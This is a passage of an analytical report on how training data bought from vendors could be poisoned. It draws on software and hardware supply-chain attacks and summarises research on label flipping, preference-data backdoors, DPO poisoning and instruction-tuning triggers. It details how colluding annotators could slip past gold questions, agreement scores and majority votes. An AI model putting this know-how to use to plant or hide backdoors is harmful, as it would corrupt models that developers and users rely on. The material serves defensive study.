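The breach also affected Fireworks' customers. The intruders stole Uber drivers' personal data, and state filings show at least 7,870 people affected in three states, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers, reportedly including driver's licence*. Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to classify customers' AI use and to run open models. It learned only on November 6 that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

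*An update on our recent security incident*, from the AI coding tool company Cursor, says the breach began with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to old records, mostly from 2025, of work by Cursor's coding agent. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) adds that the key was read-only and that the exposed records came from fewer than 0.05% of users. But some of the records contained credentials for other services, which the attackers used to get further into Cursor's systems.

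On October 29, attackers placed malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on a server behind Cursor's add-on marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to code that tried to open their computers to remote control (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

The attackers therefore started with a read-only key and ended up distributing altered software. A vendor may be right that an intruder had "read-only" access to its files, but those files may contain a password that lets the intruder change something else. Records of coding agents are especially risky because agents use passwords in their work. No published account of the Fireworks incidents mentions altered training data, but an intruder could have altered it in the same way if one of the leaked credentials had given access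 to it.

### Why theft is easier to notice than alteration

Thieves who want money usually have to reveal the theft to get it. Lapsus$ posted samples because buyers want proof that the seller has the data. Fireworks linked its break-ins to a wave of attacks in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense. Google's investigators reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, which a victim would notice even if it had missed the break-in.

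Theft can also go unnoticed, because a spy who copies a dataset has no reason to advertise it and warning systems may fail. Uber's alerts never went off because the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). But a thief has to move the data out, and four terabytes is a conspicuous amount to send from a company's network. Someone who rewrites 300 answers of 500 words each has to upload only about one megabyte, roughly a four-millionth as much, and the files stay where they were.

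The altered software in these cases was discovered within a day, for reasons that mostly do not apply to training data. The malicious LiteLLM ran as soon as people installed it, on so many machines that 13 users reported it to PyPI. FutureSearch could also see that LiteLLM's public code repository had no release matching the version on PyPI. A rewritten training answer does nothing until a customer trains a model on it, perhaps months later, and a backdoor may stay hidden long after that. A customer who suspects a commissioned dataset also has no public original to compare it with.

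For this reason, the lack of known cases of intruders altering a vendor's training data is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A better reason to think the intruders at Mercor left the data alone is that they seem to have wanted money, and they could sell a copy without altering the data.

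## What software and hardware supply-chain attacks teach

Nobody has published a case of an intruder altering a data vendor's training data. But attackers have altered software on its way to customers, and investigators have worked out how several of these attacks worked and what revealed them. Security engineers call them supply-chain attacks because the attacker reaches the victim through something a trusted supplier provides.

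### A compiler that hid its own flaw

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the form a computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains why someone who has read all the source code may still be running a program that differs from it.

Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. The first change made it add a second password, which he knew, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, so that he could log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this. But the compiler also compiled new versions of itself. The second change made it recognize its own source code and put both changes into the new copy. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary and deleted the changes from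 the source. From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which in turn produced a compromised login program.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He expected such flaws to be harder to find at lower levels of a computer and almost impossible to find in microcode, the instructions built into a processor.

Thompson did carry out the attack inside his own organization, according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes that relies on forum posts. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the hidden code, and then accidentally removed the hidden code while rebuilding the compiler. It is unclear how long the hidden code had been there.

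David A. Wheeler set out a defence against compromised compilers in a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit. An attacker could pass this test only by planting the same flaw in both compilers.

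### A genuine signature on a compromised product

Large companies and government agencies use SolarWinds's Orion software to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers planted a backdoor in Orion. A backdoor in ordinary software is a hidden way into the computer that runs it.

SolarWinds could not establish how the attackers first got in. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Months later, the company reported that the attackers had used stolen credentials to study its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to Orion.

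The attackers added a backdoor to SolarWinds' Orion software by putting a program on the server that compiled it, without ever changing the company's stored source code. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the program worked. Every second, it checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original when the compiler finished. It made the swap only if the original file was exactly the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have caused an error that developers would investigate.

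SolarWinds then signed the altered updates, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) documents. A digital signature lets a customer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The compromised updates passed both checks. A signature on training data would likewise not reveal a change made before the vendor signed it.

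Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions of Orion, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. The Washington Times (2021) gives a slightly higher count: nine federal agencies and 100 companies. One customer had reported suspicious activity earlier, and SolarWinds investigated it with that customer and two security companies but did not find the backdoor. In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, still unnoticed.

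FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found the backdoor. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress that the investigation began with an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). People often register a second phone when they buy a new one, but this employee had not. After exhausting nearly every other lead, FireEye's investigators took Orion's binary apart and found the added code. They told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020, almost ten months after the attackers began inserting it.

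SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

### A contributor who earned trust

XZ Utils is free compression software that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement, and many useful ones followed.

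*Timeline of the xz open source attack (2024)* traces how Jia Tan gained control. In the spring of 2022, several other people began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and demanding a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers used email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release the following March.

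In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in test files, which compression projects keep to check that their software copes with odd or damaged input. Nobody could review these files by reading them, and the project's notes had long warned that many of them had no better "source code" than the files themselves. Another piece of the attack, which extracted the hidden code and built it into the software, was in the packaged release but not in the public repository where developers look at changes. On some Linux systems, the attacker could then run any command without logging in.

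The xz backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing that logins to his test systems used too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-error checker was also producing warnings. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, published his findings on March 29, 2024. That was 34 days after the first compromised release and 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution. Most of the Linux versions that had adopted the release were still being tested, so the damage was probably small.

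Linux distributors responded within days. Debian went back to an older version of XZ and rebuilt the machines that compile its software. Arch Linux began building XZ from the public repository instead of the packaged release. Collin (posting as Larhzu, 2024) wrote in *xz backdoor* that he published a review of the code and clean releases two months later.

These measures deal with the hidden files and the mismatched release, but they would not stop another attacker from contributing patiently until they become a maintainer. A data vendor that promotes its most reliable annotators to reviewers runs a similar risk, because an attacker who is able to do the job can also do it well for two years.

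### A weakness in the standard itself

In the Juniper case, the company had followed an official standard, and the standard was part of the problem.

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. Computers usually produce them with a generator that calculates a long stream of random-looking numbers from a small secret number, called its state. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed one such generator, Dual EC DRBG, and the US standards agency, NIST, put it in a 2006 standard.

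Dual EC uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator takes a secret number *s* and calculates the point *sQ*. It publishes most of that point's first coordinate as its output. It also calculates *sP*, whose first coordinate becomes the next state. Now suppose that somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

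*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

Someone who knows *d* can take one output, guess the few missing digits, multiply the resulting point by *d* to get the next state, and then predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone, so outsiders can't use the weakness or tell whether whoever chose the points kept a copy of *d*.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In September 2013 the New York Times reported on leaked documents strongly implying that the NSA had built in the weakness on purpose. NIST then withdrew its recommendation and, in a November 2014 draft, dropped Dual EC from the standard. The concerns also led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

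By then somebody had already exploited Dual EC's design in equipment made by Juniper Networks, an American company. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the events from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the software in Juniper's firewalls. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC, with its own *Q*. It later assured customers that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone saw it, but a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. In 2012 an intruder changed the source code to use a different *Q*, presumably one for which the intruder knew *d*. The intruder also changed the stored answer that a ScreenOS self-test compared with the generator's output, so that the two would match.

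To confirm that the attack would work, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the devices, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and made three encrypted connections with different settings. They decrypted each one using only its recorded traffic.

Juniper found the change in an internal code review in December 2015, more than three years after it had shipped. Testing the output could not have exposed it, because the numbers looked just as random with either *Q*. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. CyberScoop reports that Juniper first restored its old *Q* and removed Dual EC only in 2016. In 2020 Juniper's lawyer blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but did not name the country.

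The altered self-test shows a risk for customers who get both their training data and the questions that test the resulting model from the same vendor. Someone who can change one may be able to change the other to match.

### Circuits added at the factory

Many companies that design chips pay an outside factory to make them, and someone at the factory could add a malicious circuit, known as a hardware trojan. In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan added one to a simple processor and had the chip manufactured, as described in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*. Their circuit used a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch on and off. Each switch adds a little charge, which leaks away when the wire is idle. A program that switches the wire fast enough fills the capacitor, and the circuit then gives that program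 privileges it should not have. The attack worked on the finished chip, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it.

Factories test finished chips by applying inputs and checking the outputs. This finds manufacturing faults, but it cannot cover every input. A circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Even testing every input might miss the Michigan circuit, which responds to a rapid sequence of events and not to any single input. Customers can compare a chip with its design under a microscope, but a full inspection destroys the chip because each layer has to be stripped away. They can inspect only a sample and must assume that the factory made the rest the same way.

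A finished language model is just as hard to test for an unknown trigger, but a customer can take apart a copy without losing the original.

The best-known allegation of a hardware attack remains unproved. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server maker, at factories in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, and Supermicro later said an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg, which relied on anonymous sources, stood by its report and made further claims in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The Michigan chip makes an attack at a factory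 plausible, but it is not evidence that this one happened.

### What code has that training data lacks

Thompson's colleague noticed an extra byte, and Freund noticed that logins took half a second longer. Malicious code can crash, slow the machine down or contact a suspicious address when it runs. A model trained on poisoned data does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word as the same model trained on clean data, so an engineer would not notice a similar slowdown.

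Code also has an original to compare with. Anyone could have found the extra line in the XZ release by comparing it with the public repository, although the difference alone would not have proved an attack, because packaged releases often contain files that the repository lacks. Developers can also compile the same source code on two machines and check that the binaries match. The hollandaise answer in the cooking assistant's training data has no correct version to compare it with, because two honest cooks would write different replies. A saved copy of the writer's submission would not help if the writer meant to mislead.

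Judgments are shorter than essays but no easier to check this way. Suppose the company buys 10,000 judgments between pairs of recipes, and two honest annotators would disagree on 25% of the pairs. If it pays a second annotator to judge every pair again, it should expect about 2,500 disagreements. If somebody has reversed 200 of the original judgments, the expected number rises only to 2,600, because the second annotator would have disagreed with about 50 of those judgments and now agrees with the reversed versions. The company probably doesn't know the honest rate precisely enough to notice the extra 100, and it can't tell which of the 2,600 disagreements come from reversed judgments.

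Reading the data has limits too. A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does by studying it long enough, but the effect of a training example depends on the model and on all the other examples, and it appears only after training. One recipe that recommends a certain butter is unremarkable, but training on 300 of them may make the assistant recommend that butter habitually.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because reviewers miss things in code too. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in Juniper's generator read the code and missed it. The XZ attacker hid the malicious code in test data, the part of the project that reviewers were least able to read.

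Rebuilding the product from source worked well against Thompson's compiler but does little against poisoned data. Thompson's source code was clean and only the binary was bad, so an independent rebuild exposed the difference. Poisoned records are part of the source a model is built from, so training a second model on them would probably reproduce the flaw.

### Where training data is easier to defend

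Data is safer to discard than code because almost no single record matters. A program with a tenth of its lines missing will probably not run, but a cooking assistant trained on 9,000 answers instead of 10,000 will be nearly as good. A customer can therefore discard a worker's whole output on suspicion alone. The main danger is that an attacker might make good records look suspicious, since what the customer discards also shapes the model.

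A customer can also buy the same work twice and compare the results, as SolarWinds did with its three builds. The two sets of judgments won't match exactly, so the customer has to look for patterns in the differences. Suppose the 200 reversed judgments were all among 400 pairs that involved butter. Two honest sets of judgments would differ on about 100 of those pairs, but an honest set and the corrupted one would differ on about 200. A company that counts disagreements by subject would see the rate for butter double, even though its overall rate had barely changed. The second set has to come from different people following separately written instructions, because two vendors that share workers or copy the same corrupted guide will make the same errors.

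Checking a random sample of a supplier's data takes little work, but it is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few answers. If someone has rewritten 300 of 10,000 answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are bad, the chance is about 10%. In either case, the reviewer still has to recognize the bad answer.

Finally, a customer can mix data from several vendors and limit how much comes from each, so that someone who corrupts one vendor controls less of the total. The protection this gives depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of poisoned records.

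All of these defences take the least work before training. Debian withdrew the compromised version of XZ the day Freund privately reported it, by reverting to an older version. A developer that finds poison in a finished model can also revert to an older one, but to keep the newer model's improvements it has to remove the poisoned records, if it can find them, and retrain.

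## Annotation firms: corrupted labels and preference judgments

An annotator who labels pictures can usually change only the labels. For a long time this seemed like too little control to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, because the standard attack both added a trigger to some training pictures and mislabeled them. A customer that supplied its own pictures and bought only the labels therefore seemed safe.

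### Backdoors planted through labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that this was wrong. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a research set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Their trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and they wanted the classifier to call any truck with the pattern a deer. No training picture contained the pattern. They first built a backdoored classifier in the old way and recorded how its parameters changed during training. Then they searched for wrong labels on clean pictures that would push a new classifier through similar changes.

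With 1,000 wrong labels, 2% of the total, the attack success rate was 99.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.7%, a drop that a customer could easily attribute to careless labelling. The attack worked less well with a trigger of only three pixels, where even 1,500 wrong labels gave a success rate of 29.9%, and on Tiny ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, where the same number gave 57%.

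Planting the backdoor by labelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many wrong labels as choosing which pictures to mislabel. A vendor that assigns pictures at random therefore makes the attack harder, because an annotator who labels a tenth of the collection will see only about 100 of the 1,000 most useful pictures. The protection is partial, because the attack weakened only gradually when Jha and colleagues designed it using a random part of the pictures.

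Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the experiment in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. With 1,500 wrong labels, the wave pattern worked on 99.7% of trucks, as in the original, but a small high-contrast patch worked on only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original. This may be because their patch covered nine pixels in one corner, while the original had a patch in every corner.

They also studied how to find the wrong labels. The usual defences examine a model trained on the suspect labels, which has already learned to fit them. One check compares each picture's label with the labels of similar pictures. When the attack turned dogs into cats, this check ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. The figure rose to 96.7% when a public image model not trained on the labels was used to measure similarity. With a related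 check on the same public model, Dey and Islam removed the truck backdoor by deleting 6% of the data, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs of classes.

All these classifiers are very small by 2026 standards, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a language model. The result still matters to chatbot developers because they train filters and safeguards on purchased labels.

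### Honest annotators and crafted inputs

An attacker may not need a dishonest annotator. Some companies save money through active learning, sending annotators only the inputs that a classifier labels with the least confidence. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) describes an attack on this process. The attacker uploads real pictures of Rottweilers with a faint pattern on top. The pattern lowers the classifier's confidence, so the system sends the pictures to annotators, who correctly label them "Rottweiler". When the company retrains the classifier on these labels, it learns to associate the pattern with Rottweilers. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of something else to get it classified as a Rottweiler.

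On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with poisoned pictures making up less than 0.1% of the training data. Its success rate averaged 68% and 48% on two collections of much smaller pictures. Designing the pattern took up to 520,000 queries to the classifier, which an alert company might notice.

The researchers then tested real annotators by attacking their own model on Amazon SageMaker, a service that passes pictures to Mechanical Turk workers. Three workers labelled each of 1,000 pictures. They gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.1% of the patterned pictures, and the right label to 99.1% of the clean ones. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a later attack of the same type that reached success rates of up to 94% with 0.5 to 1% of the data.

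No check on the annotators would stop this attack, because their answers are correct, so the customer has to check where the inputs came from. The experiments cover only image classifiers, but outsiders also influence what annotators see in chatbot work. For example, OpenAI's Project Lily asks contractors to judge replies to real users' prompts.

### Gold questions and agreement scores

One standard way for vendors to catch annotators who give wrong answers is to mix gold questions, whose answers the vendor already knows, into the real work. Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 items, of which 50 are gold questions, and deliberately corrupts 30 without knowing which are which. The chance that none of the 30 is a gold question is about 21%, and on average one or two will be. If honest annotators miss two or three gold questions through carelessness, one or two more will not stand out.

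Gold questions work much better against spammers than against saboteurs, because spammers get a large share of them wrong. Gold questions need clear answers, so they tend to be the items that a careful saboteur would leave alone. A saboteur who corrupts only recipes that mention butter will fail a gold question only if it mentions butter.

A vendor can also give the same item to several annotators and measure how often they agree. Some agreement is luck, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

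kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If two annotators pick the better recipe in each pair and agree on 75% of the pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A low kappa shows that the annotators are careless, the guide is vague or the question is hard. Colluders who follow the same rule agree perfectly, so a high kappa doesn't show that annotators are honest.

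### How many colluders can win a vote

Giving each item to several annotators also lets the vendor take a majority vote. Suppose colluders do a share *p* of the work, and the vendor assigns three annotators to each item at random. The colluders control an item if they hold at least two of its three places. The probability of exactly two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability of three is *p*³, so together they control

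3*p*² − 2*p*³

of the items. At *p* = 5% that is 0.7% of items, and at *p* = 10% it is 2.8%. With one annotator per item they would control 5% and 10%. The advantage disappears if the colluders do half the work, and beyond that point voting helps them.

The calculation assumes that tasks are assigned at random. If contractors pick tasks from a dashboard, colluders can pick the same ones. Specialization has a similar effect. Colluders who make up 5% of a vendor's workforce but 40% of its pastry chefs would control 35% of the pastry questions. The share *p* must also count accounts, not people, because one person may run dozens of rented accounts.

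A less obvious assumption is that honest annotators always agree. On a close question, an honest annotator may take the colluders' side. Suppose each honest annotator has a 25% chance of preferring the worse of two recipes. With no colluders, a three-way vote picks the worse recipe 15.6% of the time. If colluders do 10% of the work and always vote for the worse recipe, that rises to 24.8%, a gain of 9.2 percentage points. With a single annotator per item, the same colluders would raise the rate from 25% to 32.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. So on close questions a majority vote gives better answers overall but doesn't reduce the colluders' influence.

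Colluders are harder to spot if they cheat on only some items. At *p* = 10%, a colluder has no partner on 81% of items and would lose the vote there if the honest annotators agreed, so someone who cheated on every item would soon have a conspicuous record of disagreement. Someone who cheats only on recipes with butter, which are 1% of the work, dissents less than one extra time in 100 items. But the group controls only 2.8% of the butter recipes, or 28 items in a dataset of 100,000. If the colluders can tell one another which items they have, they can cheat only where they hold a majority, and the honest third annotator will then appear to be mistaken.

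### What a reversed judgment does to a model

Preference data is full of contested questions. Training a reward model on it means reducing a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model's scores disagree with the annotator. If the chosen answer scores *c* and the rejected one scores *r*, the loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(*r* − *c*)).

Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's score, *c*, relative to the rejected response's score, *r*, with a strength of 1 / (1 + e^(*c* − *r*)). A reversed judgment therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Suppose the model scores the better of two recipes two points higher. An honest judgment increases that lead with a strength of 0.12. A reversed judgment makes the better recipe the rejected one, so training reduces the lead with a strength of 0.88.

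Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a reward model. It replaces the score with *β* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability the chatbot now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave the answer before DPO training, and *β* is a constant the developer sets. A reversed judgment therefore directly makes the chatbot more likely to write the worse answer.

Corrupted judgments do less damage when more honest judgments contradict them. If 75% of annotators prefer clear recipes to long-winded ones, the reward model will learn to score clear recipes about 1.1 points higher. Reversing a random 10% of the judgments reduces that lead to 0.85, and eliminating it would take 50%. Honest judgments don't offer this protection against a backdoor triggered by, for example, an invented village's name that appears only in the saboteur's prompts, because every judgment about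 the village comes from the saboteur.

### Three experiments with preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two replies as better. The annotator's goal is a chatbot that obeys any harmful request containing the word. They simulated the attack with two Llama 2 models and about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset.

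In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot praise or criticize one of six names, such as Coca-Cola, without any trigger. They added new pairs of replies instead of reversing existing judgments, and in most of these pairs a planted reply was marked as better. They also put planted replies among the example answers for fine-tuning. The chatbot then went through three rounds in which it generated 32 replies to each prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model scored highest.

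In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 open models with DPO. In one test, when a prompt contained a trigger, the preferred reply mentioned a chosen company or political topic. In another, reversed judgments trained the models to give worse answers when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Share of preference data poisoned | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the final chatbot |
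|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | With the secret word present, it preferred the safer reply 44% of the time, down from 75% | Too little for a general backdoor |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | The figure fell to about 28% | The secret word unlocked harmful replies on new subjects |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6%, depending on the dataset | It preferred planted replies to the original best ones 80 to 95% of the time | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
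| Fu and colleagues, chosen names | 3% | None, because DPO has no reward model | Average success from under 1% to 82%, depending on the model |

In the first two experiments, the poisoned reward models did as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a customer that tested them only on such comparisons would not have detected the poisoning.

A reward model is much easier to corrupt than the chatbot it trains. The reward model can only score what the chatbot writes, so if the chatbot rarely writes harmful replies, there are few to reward. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting 3% of the data was enough if they trained for twice as long or limited the backdoor to one subject. Their attack also required that one annotator both wrote the prompt and judged the replies, that nobody checked the judgments, and that the developer reused the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The first condition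 wouldn't hold on Project Lily, where the prompts come from users.

*Best-of-Venom* suggests that customers can make the attack harder by buying example answers from one vendor and preference judgments from another. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's replies, it seldom picked one that mentioned the planted name unless most of them did. The most successful attacks would also have been easy to notice, because the chatbot mentioned the name in answer to almost every prompt, relevant or not.

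Results in *PoisonBench* vary too widely for a single threshold to make much sense. Larger models were not consistently safer. With the same model, company name and 3% of data, changing the trigger moved the success rate from about 5% to 97%. Triggers that did not fit the surrounding text tended to work best, though reviewers are also more likely to notice them. A version of DPO designed to tolerate random label errors barely helped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead adapts DPO to deliberately reversed labels.

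The formula that Fu and colleagues fitted to their results suggests that poisoning 0.1% of the data would have almost no effect for one Llama 3 model and trigger. It predicts that the attacker's chosen company appears in 0.06% of replies with no poison and 0.07% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, rising to about 4% when 3% is poisoned and 79% when 5% is. Fu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

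Training a model to prefer certain replies also doesn't guarantee that it will write similar ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make a model speak negatively about AI. The models learned to assign the planted replies a higher probability, but this carried over only partly to the replies they generated.

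### How much corruption is enough

Theory gives some idea of when a small attack must fail. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO in a simplified chatbot that chooses replies by weighing a fixed list of features. In the recipe example, the honest judgment pushed the lead up by 0.12 and the reversed one pushed it down by 0.88, a difference of 1 that would be the same for any other lead. Each reversal therefore shifts training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the attacker has to find reversals whose shifts add up to the desired change.

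No arrow can be longer than 2*β*. If *D* measures how strongly the honest data would pull the chatbot back from the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least

*D* / (2*β*)

reversals. With *β* = 0.1 and *D* = 40, fewer than 200 reversals cannot work, however cleverly the attacker picks them. Direction matters as well. A hundred reversals that point in unrelated directions move the chatbot no further than ten that all point the same way.

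*D* is a sum over the honest judgments, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles both *D* and the minimum number of reversals. This suggests that an attacker who wants to change a chatbot's general behaviour needs a certain share of the preference data, not a fixed number of judgments. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed attackers who add new pairs in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of pairs needed also grows in proportion to the original dataset. The argument is weaker for a trigger that never occurs in honest data, because the honest judgments barely counteract the attack there.

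These proofs describe a much simpler system than a real language model, where the arrows change during training. The accompanying experiments are also small. Yang and colleagues used at most 401 real comparisons and tested whether their method could recover seven or ten reversals they had chosen themselves. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the least costly set of reversals that steers a reward model towards a chosen target.

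Random corruption of preference judgments takes far more wrong labels to affect a model than targeted poisoning does. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping judgments halved the average margin by which a reward model scored the better answer above the worse one only after 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of pairs planted a backdoor through DPO, and another in which reversing a carefully chosen 0.3% of judgments was enough to manipulate a model.

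The estimates range from 0.3% to 33% largely because the experiments measured different things. Random swaps have to outweigh honest judgments on every subject, while a backdoor has to outweigh them only where its trigger appears. Some researchers tested only the reward model, which is easy to corrupt, and others tested the finished chatbot. An attacker who can write new replies also has more freedom than one who can only reverse judgments. *Best-of-Venom* counted an attack as successful if a planted name appeared in at least 10% of replies, while Rando and Tramèr looked for harmful replies on subjects outside the training data.

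Corrupting even a small share of the judgments would take a fair number of people. On a project with 10,000 annotators who do equal amounts of work, colluders who corrupted every judgment they made would need 50 accounts to control 0.5% of the judgments and 500 to control 5%. If the vendor had three annotators answer each clear question and took the majority answer, the colluders would need about 410 accounts to control 0.5% of the results and 1,350 to control 5%. Voting triples the labelling work, so a vendor may prefer to have only a sample judged again.

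### Why reversed judgments are hard to see

Ordinary disagreement between annotators can hide 200 reversed judgments in a dataset of 10,000, and it also hides the annotators who reversed them. Suppose honest annotators agree with the majority of their colleagues on 75% of pairs. An honest annotator who judges 1,000 pairs will then agree with the majority about 750 times, though chance could easily put the count anywhere from about 723 to 777. A saboteur who reverses 30 judgments will agree about 15 fewer times, for a count near 735, which is well within that range. Ten such annotators could reverse 300 judgments in the same direction without any of them standing out.

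Testing the reward model may not reveal corrupted judgments either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the judgments lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a customer would probably take for normal variation.

Saboteurs can also choose which pairs to corrupt. In attacks that reversed judgments, Fu and colleagues prioritized pairs whose replies were about equally good overall but differed in the quality the attack was meant to damage, such as truthfulness. A second annotator judging only which reply was better would often have had no strong objection to the reversal. Asking separately about truthfulness would have exposed more of the reversals.

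A backdoor that unlocks harmful replies is much easier to detect. At the 0.5% level, Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 212 comparisons. If a vendor had a second annotator judge a random 5% of the dataset, the sample would include about 11 of these, each with an odd word in the prompt and the more harmful reply marked as better. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the odd word with a natural trigger, an angry tone combined with a violent request. A search for strange words would miss this trigger, but the second annotator would still see that the harmful reply had been marked as better.

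## Bought instruction data, tasks and graders: how little poison is enough

An attacker who writes instruction data chooses the words that the model learns to produce, whereas one who only judges replies has to wait for the chatbot to write something worth rewarding. This is partly why attacks through preference data tend to need to poison several percent of it. Instruction training pushes the model towards each word of an example answer with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model currently gives that word. A word that the model already expects with 90% probability gets a push of 0.1, while a word that it would almost never have written gets a push of nearly 1, so out-of-character answers have the strongest effect.

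The person who writes an answer often writes the question too, as Katya did in her work for Mercor. That is enough to plant a backdoor, because they can put the trigger in the question and the planted behaviour in the answer. An annotator who labels pictures supplied by others can't add either the trigger or the behaviour.

### One hundred examples in 2023

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained models to classify short texts, such as reviews and online comments, as positive or negative, or as harmless or toxic. Of roughly 5,000 training examples, 100 wrongly paired a film character's name with the favourable label. They then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks not used in training. A 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of the negative texts favourable when they contained the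 name.

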